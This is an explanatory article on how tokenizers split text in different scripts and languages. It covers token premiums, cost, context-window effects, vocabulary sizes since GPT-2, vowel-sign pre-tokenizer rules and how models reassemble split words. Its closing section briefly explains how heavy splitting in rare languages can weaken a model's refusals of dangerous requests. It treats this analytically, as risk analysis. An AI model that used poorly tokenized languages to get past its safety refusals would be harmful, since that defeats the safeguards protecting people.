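| Ol Chiki | Santali | 13.72 | 6.44 | 12.45 |

Text in the major Indian scripts now takes between one and a half and three times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's and Mistral's tokenizers. The highest ratios to English are in scripts that a tokenizer's vocabulary barely covers, and these scripts vary by developer. Khmer's ratio is over four times as high with Mistral's tokenizer as with OpenAI's, while Santali's ratio with DeepSeek's tokenizer is about half what it is with the other two.

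Other rare scripts are split to a similar degree. On OpenAI's tokenizer, Churchill and Skiena found premiums of 5.91 for Amharic and 8.10 for Shan. Serval reports premiums of 10 to 14 for Tibetan, Lao and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, on the tokenizer that splits each one most. For N'Ko, Somide found between 8.6 and 8.9 tokens per word on every tokenizer tested except Qwen3's, where the ratio was 5.96.

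These numbers depend more on how well a tokenizer's vocabulary covers a script than on the script itself. Odia and Bengali are related scripts with three-byte letters, yet Odia needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali on OpenAI's tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena found characters from only 83 of Unicode's 338 blocks in that tokenizer's vocabulary, although they had to reconstruct some of the characters from fragments. The premium is 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali on a tokenizer that Sarvam, an Indian developer, built for Indian languages.

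Partial coverage probably explains some of the intermediate values. The Santali premium is 8.93 on Qwen2.5's tokenizer, about two thirds of the 13.72 on OpenAI's. This ratio would result if Qwen2.5's tokenizer merged the two bytes that begin every Ol Chiki letter, giving two tokens per letter, while OpenAI's kept all three bytes separate.

### Script, word structure and spelling

A high token premium may not be caused by the script, because languages also differ in text length and word structure. The best way to isolate the script's effect is to write the same text in two scripts and compare the token counts.

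Arimbur and colleagues compared token counts for about 10,000 short Wikipedia texts in each of 12 South Asian languages, using the original script and a version that native speakers had written in Latin letters. The table shows the tokens for the Latin version divided by the tokens for the original, so a low value means the original script needs many more tokens than Latin letters.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | DeepSeek (V3, V4) | Mistral (Tekken) |
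|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.08 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tamil | 1.04 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Malayalam | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Punjabi | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Sinhala | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

On Mistral's tokenizer, Sinhala takes almost six times as many tokens in its own script as in Latin letters. On OpenAI's tokenizer, writing Hindi in Latin letters doesn't reduce the token count, so the extra tokens Hindi needs must come mostly from something other than its script, such as how many Hindi words and word parts the vocabulary contains in either script.

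The contrast is even sharper for Kashmiri, which is written in both Arabic and Devanagari scripts. On Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam tokenizer that covers Devanagari well but Arabic script badly, the premium is 1.74 in Devanagari and 7.25 in Arabic script. Churchill and Skiena report that, of the languages they plotted, the premium fell most for Tamasheq, a Berber language, when it was written in Latin instead of Tifinagh script.

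Differences between languages that share an alphabet are smaller but not trivial. On OpenAI's tokenizer, Serval measured premiums of 1.26 for Spanish, 1.61 for Basque (which builds long words from many parts) and 2.08 for Tahitian. The Tahitian premium is partly due to writers often typing one of the language's consonants as an apostrophe, which breaks up its words. Arimbur and colleagues found premiums between 1.8 and 2.1 for Mizo, a language of north-east India written in Latin script, on every tokenizer they tried.

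Accents may also raise token counts. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokenizer and only 1.56 for Bengali. They suggest that the vocabulary covers Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters poorly. The evidence is limited because the test set had only 120 items about programming errors, and the Yoruba versions were machine translations.

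The effect of word structure is harder to isolate. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, averaged six tokenizers and found 1.46 tokens per word in Spanish, 2.25 in Polish and 2.99 in Finnish. A Finnish word has more to encode than a Spanish one, because Finnish uses endings where Spanish uses separate words. Using translations of the same texts therefore doesn't justify Ovcharov's claim that such differences come solely from the tokenizers. Comparing similar languages is more informative. Ukrainian needs 2.66 tokens per word, while Bulgarian, which also uses Cyrillic, needs 2.33. Ovcharov suspects that Ukrainian is underrepresented in the training data.

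On OpenAI's current tokenizer, differences in language and spelling within the Latin alphabet produce premiums of up to about 2.4. The premium can exceed 13 for a script that the tokenizer barely covers.

### Price, speed and room in the context window

Most commercial providers charge by the token, so at a fixed price per token, cost rises in proportion to the premium. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. This assumes that the bot also replies in Odia and that premiums in chats match those in the test sentences. The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does, since the same English chats cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model.

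Long tasks can widen the cost gap between languages. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated an agent that adds a fixed amount of content at each step and resends its full history. The agent passed 200,000 tokens at step 29 in French and step 41 in English. Between those points, each step cost 2.8 times as much in French as in English.

A language model generates tokens one at a time, so an answer with five times as many tokens takes about five times as long to generate. Reading is less affected, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a 2019 model that only reads text, Shan sentences had almost 19 times as many tokens as English ones but took just under twice as long to process.

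The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, holds less content in proportion to the premium. A window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much content in Odia as about 25,500 tokens would in English, and only as much in Santali as about 9,300 would. The premium applies to the user's messages, the model's answers and any examples in the user's language, but not to instructions that a developer writes in English.

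Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT on summarizing news articles when its context window held only 4,096 tokens, including its answer. Most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one worked example. In most languages where examples did fit, they improved ChatGPT's results. Current windows usually have room for an example, but long documents and conversations still reach the limit much sooner in a heavily split script.

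## Have larger vocabularies reduced the gap since GPT-2?

The gap has narrowed a lot since GPT-2 for scripts such as Devanagari and Telugu, but much less for the scripts that tokenizers split most. Larger vocabularies are part of the reason, and the largest now hold about five times as many tokens as GPT-2's. Some developers also corrected a rule that had been splitting South and Southeast Asian words at every vowel sign.

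### Vocabulary sizes since 2019

Most of the vocabulary sizes below come from released tokenizer files, as counted in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* and Chiu's *TokLens* (2026). The Gemma 3 figure comes from *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), and the Qwen3.6 figure comes from Kim and Jung's *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Year | Tokens in vocabulary |
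|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 50,257 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2022–2023 | 100,277 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 128,256 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2024 | 200,019 |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2024 | 256,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 2024 | 151,665 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 2025 | about 262,000 |
| Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | 2026 | 248,044 |

Some multilingual models already had large vocabularies. Google's multilingual BERT had about 120,000 tokens in 2018, and BLOOM had 250,680 in 2022. Developers of general-purpose chat models started with small, mostly English vocabularies and later adopted similar sizes.

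Anthropic does not publish the tokenizers of its current models. Outsiders can count tokens through its service, as Serval did, but they cannot see which strings have their own tokens. Churchill and Skiena examined only one Anthropic vocabulary, that of Claude 2.1 from 2023, which has about 64,000 tokens. Chiu tested one of Google's open Gemma models, not Gemini.

### Which scripts gained

Chiu ran 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The table shows the average number of characters per token for five of the tokenizers, so higher values mean less splitting. OLMo 2 reuses GPT-4's vocabulary almost unchanged.

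| Language | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 (GPT-4's vocabulary) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Arabic | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hindi | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Thai | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Korean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Japanese | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

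English tokenization has hardly changed since 2019, because GPT-2's vocabulary already covered English well. Every other language in the table improved at least twofold between GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and Thai improved fivefold. Vocabulary size alone does not explain these gains, since Qwen2.5's vocabulary is larger than Llama 3.1's but splits Hindi almost as heavily as GPT-4's does.

The gap between Japanese and English token counts is a bit less than half as large for Gemma 2 as for GPT-2, whether measured per word or per character. Per word, GPT-2 used 56 times as many tokens in Japanese as in English, and Gemma 2 still uses about 26 times as many. Per character, Chiu reports a ratio of 8.8 for GPT-2, 3.7 for Gemma 2 and 4.2 for Qwen2.5. Chiu's best-known result, that newer tokenizers have reduced the gap from 56 times to under 4, overstates the progress because it compares a per-word ratio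 with a per-character ratio.

The per-word ratio means little for Japanese, because Chiu split the text at spaces, which Japanese does not put between words. GPT-2 used 91.1 tokens per Japanese "word" at about 0.7 characters per token, so the average "word" was around 60 characters long, about the length of a whole sentence.

None of Chiu's languages uses a rare script, but Churchill and Skiena included several languages that GPT-2 split much more heavily. The token premiums for those languages show where each increase in vocabulary size helped.

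| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | – | 1.80 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

OpenAI doubled its vocabulary between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but Armenian did not benefit. Meta then built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding about 28,000 tokens to GPT-4's. That nearly halved the premium for Hindi but did not change it for Telugu, presumably because few or none of the new tokens were Telugu. The large improvement for most of these languages came with GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), a short greeting in Gujarati shrinks from 145 tokens to 33, while the English version goes from 27 to 24.

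In the Microsoft blog post *Exploring the New Frontier of AI*, mrajguru (2024) compared GPT-4's and GPT-4o's tokenizers on machine-translated documents in 21 South Asian languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average document fell from 4,775 tokens to 957 in Malayalam and from 6,074 to 2,432 in Odia, but stayed at 6,715 in Manipuri. The identical Manipuri counts suggest that the translations used the language's own Meitei script and that neither vocabulary had any useful merges for it.

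The even lower premiums reported for some older multilingual tokenizers are misleading. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of only 0.29 for Chinese on T5, a Google model from 2019, and suggest that its vocabulary included many Chinese characters. By their own count, it contained only ten three-byte characters, so it can have had hardly any Chinese ones. T5's tokenizer must have replaced stretches of Chinese with its unknown token, which shortens the sequence by discarding the text. This probably also explains multilingual BERT's premium of 0.49 for Shan.

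### Why more tokens do not reach every script

Tokenizers merge the most frequent pairs of tokens, so the mix of languages in the training text determines which languages gain from a larger vocabulary. Kim and Jung, researchers at Samsung, tested this by training byte-level tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes on the same web text in 101 languages. The table gives the average number of tokens per sentence on FLORES-200.

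| Language (script) | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 34.9 | 27.2 | 26.3 | −25% |
| Armenian (Armenian) | 93.0 | 54.4 | 47.0 | −49% |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 82.0 | 51.1 | 43.7 | −47% |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 111.7 | 95.3 | 92.8 | −17% |
| Central Atlas Tamazight (Tifinagh) | 269.2 | 269.1 | 203.2 | −25% |

Amharic and Armenian, which were in the training text, improved much faster than English. Tamazight, a Berber language written in the Tifinagh script, had no text of its own there, and an eightfold increase in vocabulary size made no difference to it. Its letters still took three tokens each until the vocabulary reached 256,000, when the common ones began to take two, presumably because the tokenizer had merged the opening bytes they share.

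Bengali had training text but improved less than English, so its premium rose. Hindi fell by only 5.6% on a variant of the tokenizer that treats Devanagari almost identically. Kim and Jung found that inequality in token premiums across all the languages increased slightly, from a Gini coefficient of 0.219 with the smallest vocabulary to 0.225 with the largest. The coefficient is 0 if every language has the same premium and approaches 1 as the differences become extreme.

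Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, found the opposite for English and ten languages spoken in Southeast Asia. When they expanded a standard tokenizer from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the mean premium fell from 1.93 to 1.61 and the Gini coefficient from 0.243 to 0.203. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in language coverage and vocabulary size. Every language that Lee and colleagues tested was in the tokenizer's training text, though Lao had only 236 sentences out of a million, and 135,000 tokens is about 12,000 per language. Kim and Jung's largest vocabulary allows about 2,500 per training language, and their test also includes many languages that were not in the training text. Lee and colleagues still found a gap between scripts. With 90,000 tokens, the mean premium was 1.30 for languages in the Latin alphabet and 2.18 for Burmese, Khmer,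 Lao, Tamil and Thai.

Two vocabularies of the same size can split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. Mistral's Tekken has 131,072 tokens, but according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), none are in the Odia script, which explains Tekken's Odia premium of almost 13. A tokenizer of equal size built for Indian languages has 725 Odia tokens and needs less than a quarter as many tokens as Tekken for Odia text.

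Rebalancing the training text need not increase the number of tokens used for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained on text in about 200 languages. With a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's, it needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer for English and for 161 of the 204 languages in FLORES-200. With a vocabulary of 524,288 tokens, it needs fewer for 203 of them. Some of the savings come from letting a token span several words. The developers have not yet trained a model with the latest version to see whether the savings affect quality.

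### What a larger vocabulary costs

Each token needs a vector in the model's embedding table. In many models it needs another vector of the same length in an output table, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The cost is then:

parameters = 2 × vocabulary size × vector length

The models that Lee and colleagues trained have about 1.5 billion parameters. Each token in the vocabulary has one vector for input and another for output, each with 2,048 numbers, so it adds 4,096 parameters. A vocabulary of 90,000 tokens takes up 369 million parameters, a quarter of the model, and leaves about 1.1 billion for the layers. In a model of this size, GPT-4o's 200,019 tokens would take up 819 million parameters, and Qwen3.6's 248,044 would take up just over a billion, almost as many as the layers. Models that use the same vectors for input and output need half as many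 parameters for their vocabulary.

A large vocabulary takes up a much smaller share of a large model's parameters. In a 70-billion-parameter model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, GPT-4o's vocabulary would take 3.3 billion parameters, less than 5% of the total. This helps explain why small models have small vocabularies. Kim and Jung note that compact models built mainly for English often have 32,000 to 50,000 tokens.

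However, the extra parameters needed do not explain why a rare script has no tokens at all. Adding 725 Odia tokens to the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take about 3 million parameters, or 0.2% of the total. Developers can also make room by removing less useful tokens. Granite's developers cut the roughly 200,000-token vocabulary of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models to 180,000 with a negligible effect on tokens per word, although their test may not have included rare scripts.

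### The rule that split words at vowel signs

Bengali and Hindi probably improved so little in Kim and Jung's experiment because of the pre-tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer forms any tokens. No token can cross a chunk boundary. This usually keeps a tokenizer from adding word combinations such as "the cat" to its vocabulary.

Kim and Jung used GPT-2's pre-tokenizer, which defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. That works for English but not for abugidas, the type of script used for most languages of India and mainland Southeast Asia. In an abugida, each consonant letter has a built-in vowel, and writers change that vowel by attaching a sign to the letter. Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters, so GPT-2's rule ends the word at each one. The Nepali word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, and the rule cuts it into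 six chunks: *na*, *-e*, *pa*, *-ā*, *la* and *-ī*.

Every chunk becomes at least one token, so neither more training text nor a larger vocabulary can bring the token count below the number of chunks. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* calculates this minimum as 4.67 tokens per word for Nepali. If the rule also accepts marks as part of a word, the minimum drops to 1.14.

The researchers found the problem while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali. They assumed its Nepali token count was high because it had too little Nepali text, but adding more made no difference. They then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule counted marks as part of a word. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and was trained on 2,000 megabytes of text, half of it English. The table shows tokens per word.

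| Language | Minimum, letters only | Result, letters only | Result, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

With the old rule, every tokenizer came within about 2% of the minimum, so the rule alone determined the result. Changing the rule cut the Nepali token count to a third. English words needed about 2% more tokens, because whole Nepali words now competed for places in the vocabulary. General-purpose tokenizers would gain less, because no such language would make up half their training text.

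A second experiment varied the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%. Over that range, the average number of tokens per word fell only from 4.84 to 4.76 under the old rule, but from 1.97 to 1.47 under the new one. Developers can use this as a test. If adding text in a language doesn't reduce its token count, a shortage of text is probably not the reason the count is high.

To test how the choice of rule affects models, the researchers also trained three small models of 268 million parameters and measured how many bits each used per byte of unseen Nepali text, where fewer is better. After training on equal numbers of tokens, the model with the new rule used 0.3899 and the one with the old rule used 0.4080. But the new rule packs more text into each token, so the new-rule model had also trained on more text. The researchers trained a third model, with the old rule, on the same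 amount of text as the new-rule model. This took 1.59 times as much compute, and the model used 0.3925 bits per byte. The difference between 0.3899 and 0.3925 is too small to be conclusive, because the researchers trained each model only once.

In a comparison of 26 languages, the old rule split words in all 17 abugidas. It produced nine times as many chunks as the new rule in Thai, but only 1.5 times as many in Tibetan, where punctuation already separates the syllables. Languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese characters were unaffected. Arabic and Hebrew are mostly unaffected because modern texts usually leave out the vowel marks, but in a sample sentence that included them, the old rule produced over six times as many chunks. Amharic is also unaffected because Unicode encodes each consonant-vowel combination as a single letter, which is consistent with its rapid improvement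 in Kim and Jung's experiment.

GPT-4o's tokenizer counts marks as part of a word, and those of BLOOM and Gemma 2 do not split text at letters. The drop in the Telugu premium from 8.44 with GPT-4 to 1.96 with GPT-4o therefore reflects both a better rule and a larger vocabulary, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The rule cannot explain the similar drop for Armenian, an alphabet without vowel signs, so the new vocabulary must also have mattered a great deal. A good rule is not enough either, since DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer accepts marks but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which the researchers attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

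Many models in use still have a letters-only rule. In a study published in August 2026, the researchers checked the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of the 1,345 text-generation models they could classify, 63.3% had such a rule, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads over 30 days. Many of the models are copies or adaptations of one another, but the share was still 52.9% when the researchers counted each distinct tokenizer once. Qwen3 has the rule, but Qwen3.5 does not.

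The census measures how widespread the rule is, not how much harm it does. The rule makes no difference to someone who uses a model only in English. The more common of its two versions, used by Llama 3 and Qwen3, is also less severe than GPT-2's. It lets a chunk begin with a single mark, so a vowel sign can join the consonant after it and *nepālī* becomes four chunks instead of six. As a result, Llama 3 uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, while GPT-2's version requires at least 4.67.

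## Does heavy splitting make a model understand less?

Heavy splitting probably does make a model understand less, but the effect is smaller than might be expected from the token counts. A model can learn to rebuild words from fragments, and it seems to do this better in languages it was trained on, even when the tokenizer splits them more heavily. Most of the evidence cannot separate the effect of splitting from that of scarce training text.

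### How a model puts a word back together

A fragment often means nothing by itself. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model has to combine the four fragments' vectors before its later layers can use the word's meaning. It does this mainly at the last fragment, because it processes text from left to right and only the last of the four positions has access to the whole word.

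In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that test what information a model's activations hold, to identify the current token and the ones just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens when it forms a representation of the whole word.

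Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether models combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. They took the activation at a word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B reproduced 77.4% of multi-token English words from at least one layer, most often from layers 5 to 7. The other 22.6% may have no unified representation in the model. They also split common words that normally take one token, and used a different test to look for the original word in the activations. They found it in at least one layer for 93.2% of these words, and for 66% of words with a typo.

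Each layer of a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that attention first gathers information from the earlier fragments and that the feed-forward parts then retrieve the whole word. In 85% of the words they examined, a feed-forward part added the word's concept to the last token's vector before the full word emerged there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the two steps more directly by swapping activations between runs of a model on English words. They found that in Llama 2 7B, a two-token word comes together as follows:

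1. The two fragments enter the model as separate embeddings.
2. In the second layer, attention adds a weak signal about the first fragment to the vector of the last one.
3. The feed-forward part of the same layer combines this signal with the last fragment's own vector. The result resembles the vector the model would have produced for the intact word.
4. Later layers work with this combined vector.

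Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that the model normally reads as one token and split them artificially. They scored each split by how closely the final fragment's activation near the end of the model matched the intact word's, with 1 being a perfect match. "Po" + "or" scored 0.91, but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48. They then ran "err" + "or" again and replaced the second layer's attention output with the one from "po" + "or". This made the model process the word much more like "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the replacement closed 53% of the gap in similarity.

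Busigin and Pinter also tested pairs that share their first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). For these pairs, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part determines whether the combination succeeds. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested.

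When a model fails to combine the pieces of a word, its predictions for what comes next change. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". If it is split into "advance" and "d", which looks like the better split, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth.

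Words split into more tokens take a few more layers to assemble. Two-token words were mostly assembled by the third of Llama 2's 32 layers, three-token words by the sixth, and six-token words by the seventh. The middle tokens help by passing information along. If this trend continued, a nine-token Amharic word would be assembled within the first third of the model.

That extrapolation is uncertain. The test words were common English words, and the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't be used on a script without whole-word tokens.

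In the blog post *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* (2026), the developer Omar Kamali argues that a model's middle layers have to repair badly split words, which leaves less capacity for reasoning. Kamali acknowledges that no single study had shown every step from bad splits to worse reasoning. Busigin and Pinter's experiments, published three months later, suggest that the repair is mostly finished before the middle layers, at least in English.

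### Assembly in heavily split scripts

Mehta and colleagues applied Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to 14 languages, mainly using Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that models build words in stages. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The activation at "ay" yields "Lay" in the first layer, and the activation at "la" yields the full name in the fifth. The same gradual merging occurred in several languages, including Gujarati.

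Odia is a harder case. Qwen3's tokenizer uses almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English text with a similar number of characters. That is roughly two tokens per Odia character, so the model has to assemble characters as well as words. It can do this at least some of the time. Mehta and colleagues added the word parts that the model had assembled to its vocabulary, which greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for Odia and Burmese.

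The method worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support. These include Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho, which use the Latin alphabet and need less than two and a half times as many tokens as English. Mehta and colleagues' explanation is that the model's activations are weaker in languages it was not explicitly trained on. Amharic shows the same pattern in reading comprehension, where random guessing would score 25%:

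| Language | Officially supported by Qwen3 | Tokens relative to English | Reading comprehension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | Yes | 6.80 | 68.9 |
| Odia | Yes | 9.79 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | Yes | 9.02 | 61.6 |
| Amharic | No | 4.12 | 47.6 |

Amharic is the least heavily split of the four languages, yet it has the lowest score. If splitting were the main obstacle, Odia and Burmese should score lowest. But the comparison covers only four languages, and the scores come from versions of the model with added tokens for each language, so the original model's scores may differ.

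### Token counts and test scores

Higher token counts do tend to go with lower scores when more languages are compared. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages, most of which use the Latin alphabet. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The trend was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after a correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with an estimated drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

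Ten of the 12 results came from four open models with at most 35 billion parameters. Larger models may cope better with splitting, but 16 languages are too few to detect moderate effects reliably. For example, GPT-4o's estimated drops were about as large as those of the much smaller Phi-4, but less certain.

Lundin and colleagues did not hold training data fixed, and they say their results probably reflect both splitting and a lack of data. The scores they report for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are more informative, because both models use the same tokenizer. DeepSeek built them from the same base model, then trained R1 to reason at length before answering. The average score in African languages was 54.0% for V3 and 67.1% for R1, while their English scores were almost the same (88.4% and 90.0%). The gap between English and the African languages was therefore a third smaller for R1, even though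 text was split in the same way. Further training can thus make up for part of any harm from heavy splitting.

Chiu compared seven models in 11 languages on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam-style benchmark. The best predictor of a model's score in a language was the share of words that its tokenizer kept whole. Scores were 5.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in this share, or 4.3 points higher after Chiu controlled for the number of Wikipedia articles in the language, a rough proxy for training data. Tokens per word did not significantly predict scores in either analysis, but it did when Chiu used a different proxy for training data. In a separate comparison of 22 models on English benchmarks, none of the tokenizer measures predicted scores, perhaps because tokenizers differ so little in English.

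Chiu also describes a "controlled experiment" with five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer and training data. A tenfold increase in parameters added 34.9 points in English but only 25.8 in Hindi, and languages with more whole-word tokens generally gained more. The experiment does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because it compares languages and Qwen2.5 was presumably trained on far more English than Hindi. The relationship persisted after Chiu controlled for Wikipedia size, but that is a weak indicator of the actual training mix.

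### Why loss per token is misleading

Experiments that change only the script or the tokenizer usually measure loss instead of exam scores. Loss measures how well the model predicted the text that came next, and lower is better. A token that the model gave probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits to the loss, so a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and 1/64 adds six.

Researchers often report the average loss per token, which makes heavy splitting look better than it is because many fragments are easy to predict. For example, suppose two models predict the Amharic word ሰላም (*selam*, "peace"). One has a single token for the word and gives it a probability of 1/64. The other writes it as nine bytes, with the probabilities below. The opening bytes of later letters are nearly certain, so they add almost nothing to the total loss.

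| Letter | First byte | Second byte | Third byte | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ሰ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5 bits |
| ላ | about 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 bits |
| ም | about 1 | about 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total is nine bits, which we can divide by the number of tokens, characters or bytes:

| Measure | One token | Nine byte tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole word | 1/64 | 1/512 |
| Total loss | 6 bits | 9 bits |
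| Loss per token | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss per character | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss per byte | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The byte model looks six times better by loss per token, although it gave the correct word only an eighth of the probability that the other model did. Loss per character and loss per byte both rank the models correctly, because the word has three characters and nine bytes however the tokenizer splits it.

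Neither loss per character nor loss per byte is reliable for comparing languages. A loss of six bits on the English word "peace" would be 1.2 bits per character and 1.2 per byte. The byte model's Amharic prediction then looks worse than the English one per character (3.0) but better per byte (1.0), because each Amharic letter takes three bytes. When sentences are translations of each other, comparing the total loss per sentence is fairer.

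### Changing only the script or the tokenizer

In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) tested mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that predict hidden words in a text, on the same sentences written in two spellings. One spelling needed about three times as many tokens per word as the other, and its loss per character was 19.7% higher in mBERT and 47.1% higher in XLM-R.

This apparently direct evidence that splitting hurts has serious weaknesses. Dixit and Dixit do not name the scripts or control for how much text the models had seen in each, so the more heavily split version may simply have been less familiar. Converting the text to the other spelling and back also produced errors equal to 31% of its characters, and garbled text is harder to predict. The losses, between 8 and 18 bits per character, are so high that the models apparently could hardly predict the text in either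 spelling.

Meister's experiment is much better controlled, because the models were trained on the same data and differed only in their tokenizers. In the 31 languages on which they were trained, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per word was associated with a loss 0.018 bits per byte higher. The effect is consistent, but it is only about 1.5% of a typical loss.

The effect on grammar was even smaller. Meister gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical agreement and checked whether they gave the correct one a higher probability. Across 24 languages, neither tokens per word nor compression (how much text each token holds) was significantly related to accuracy. Splitting individual characters was significantly related to accuracy, but an increase of one standard deviation in such splitting went with a drop of only half a percentage point. We can't draw conclusions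 about reading comprehension from this experiment, because these small models scored no better than chance on that test.

The Nepali experiment described earlier suggests the same thing. With the same training text, splitting words at vowel signs raised the compute needed far more than it raised the loss. Heavy splitting may therefore increase compute more than it reduces understanding, provided the developers are willing to pay for the extra tokens.

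The effect on particular words may be larger than the average. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025) in which giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it in two, raised its probability by up to 17 times, or about four bits in the terms of the example above.

The relationship reverses in languages missing from training (see the section on bytes). Across 215 languages, 184 of them absent from the training data, tokenizers that produced more tokens per word tended to have lower loss (a rank correlation of −0.57). Training the tokenizer on six languages instead of 31 also lowered the average loss. The lower loss means only that the models' wrong guesses were less confident, not that the models understood these languages better.

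Equal token counts do not guarantee better results. One of Meister's tokenizers, designed to split languages equally, had the lowest inequality of all, but the model that used it had one of the highest losses among comparable models. Meister suggests, without having tested it, that the tokenizer gave many tokens to languages with little text, so the model rarely saw those tokens in training.

### What poor understanding means for safety

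If splitting prevents a model from recognising the word that makes a request dangerous, the model may not refuse. But it also needs that word to give a harmful answer. Without it, the model may misread the request as a harmless one and answer that instead, or write something irrelevant, as models sometimes do in safety tests. Heavy splitting therefore creates a danger only if the model understands the request well enough to help but not well enough to see that it should refuse.

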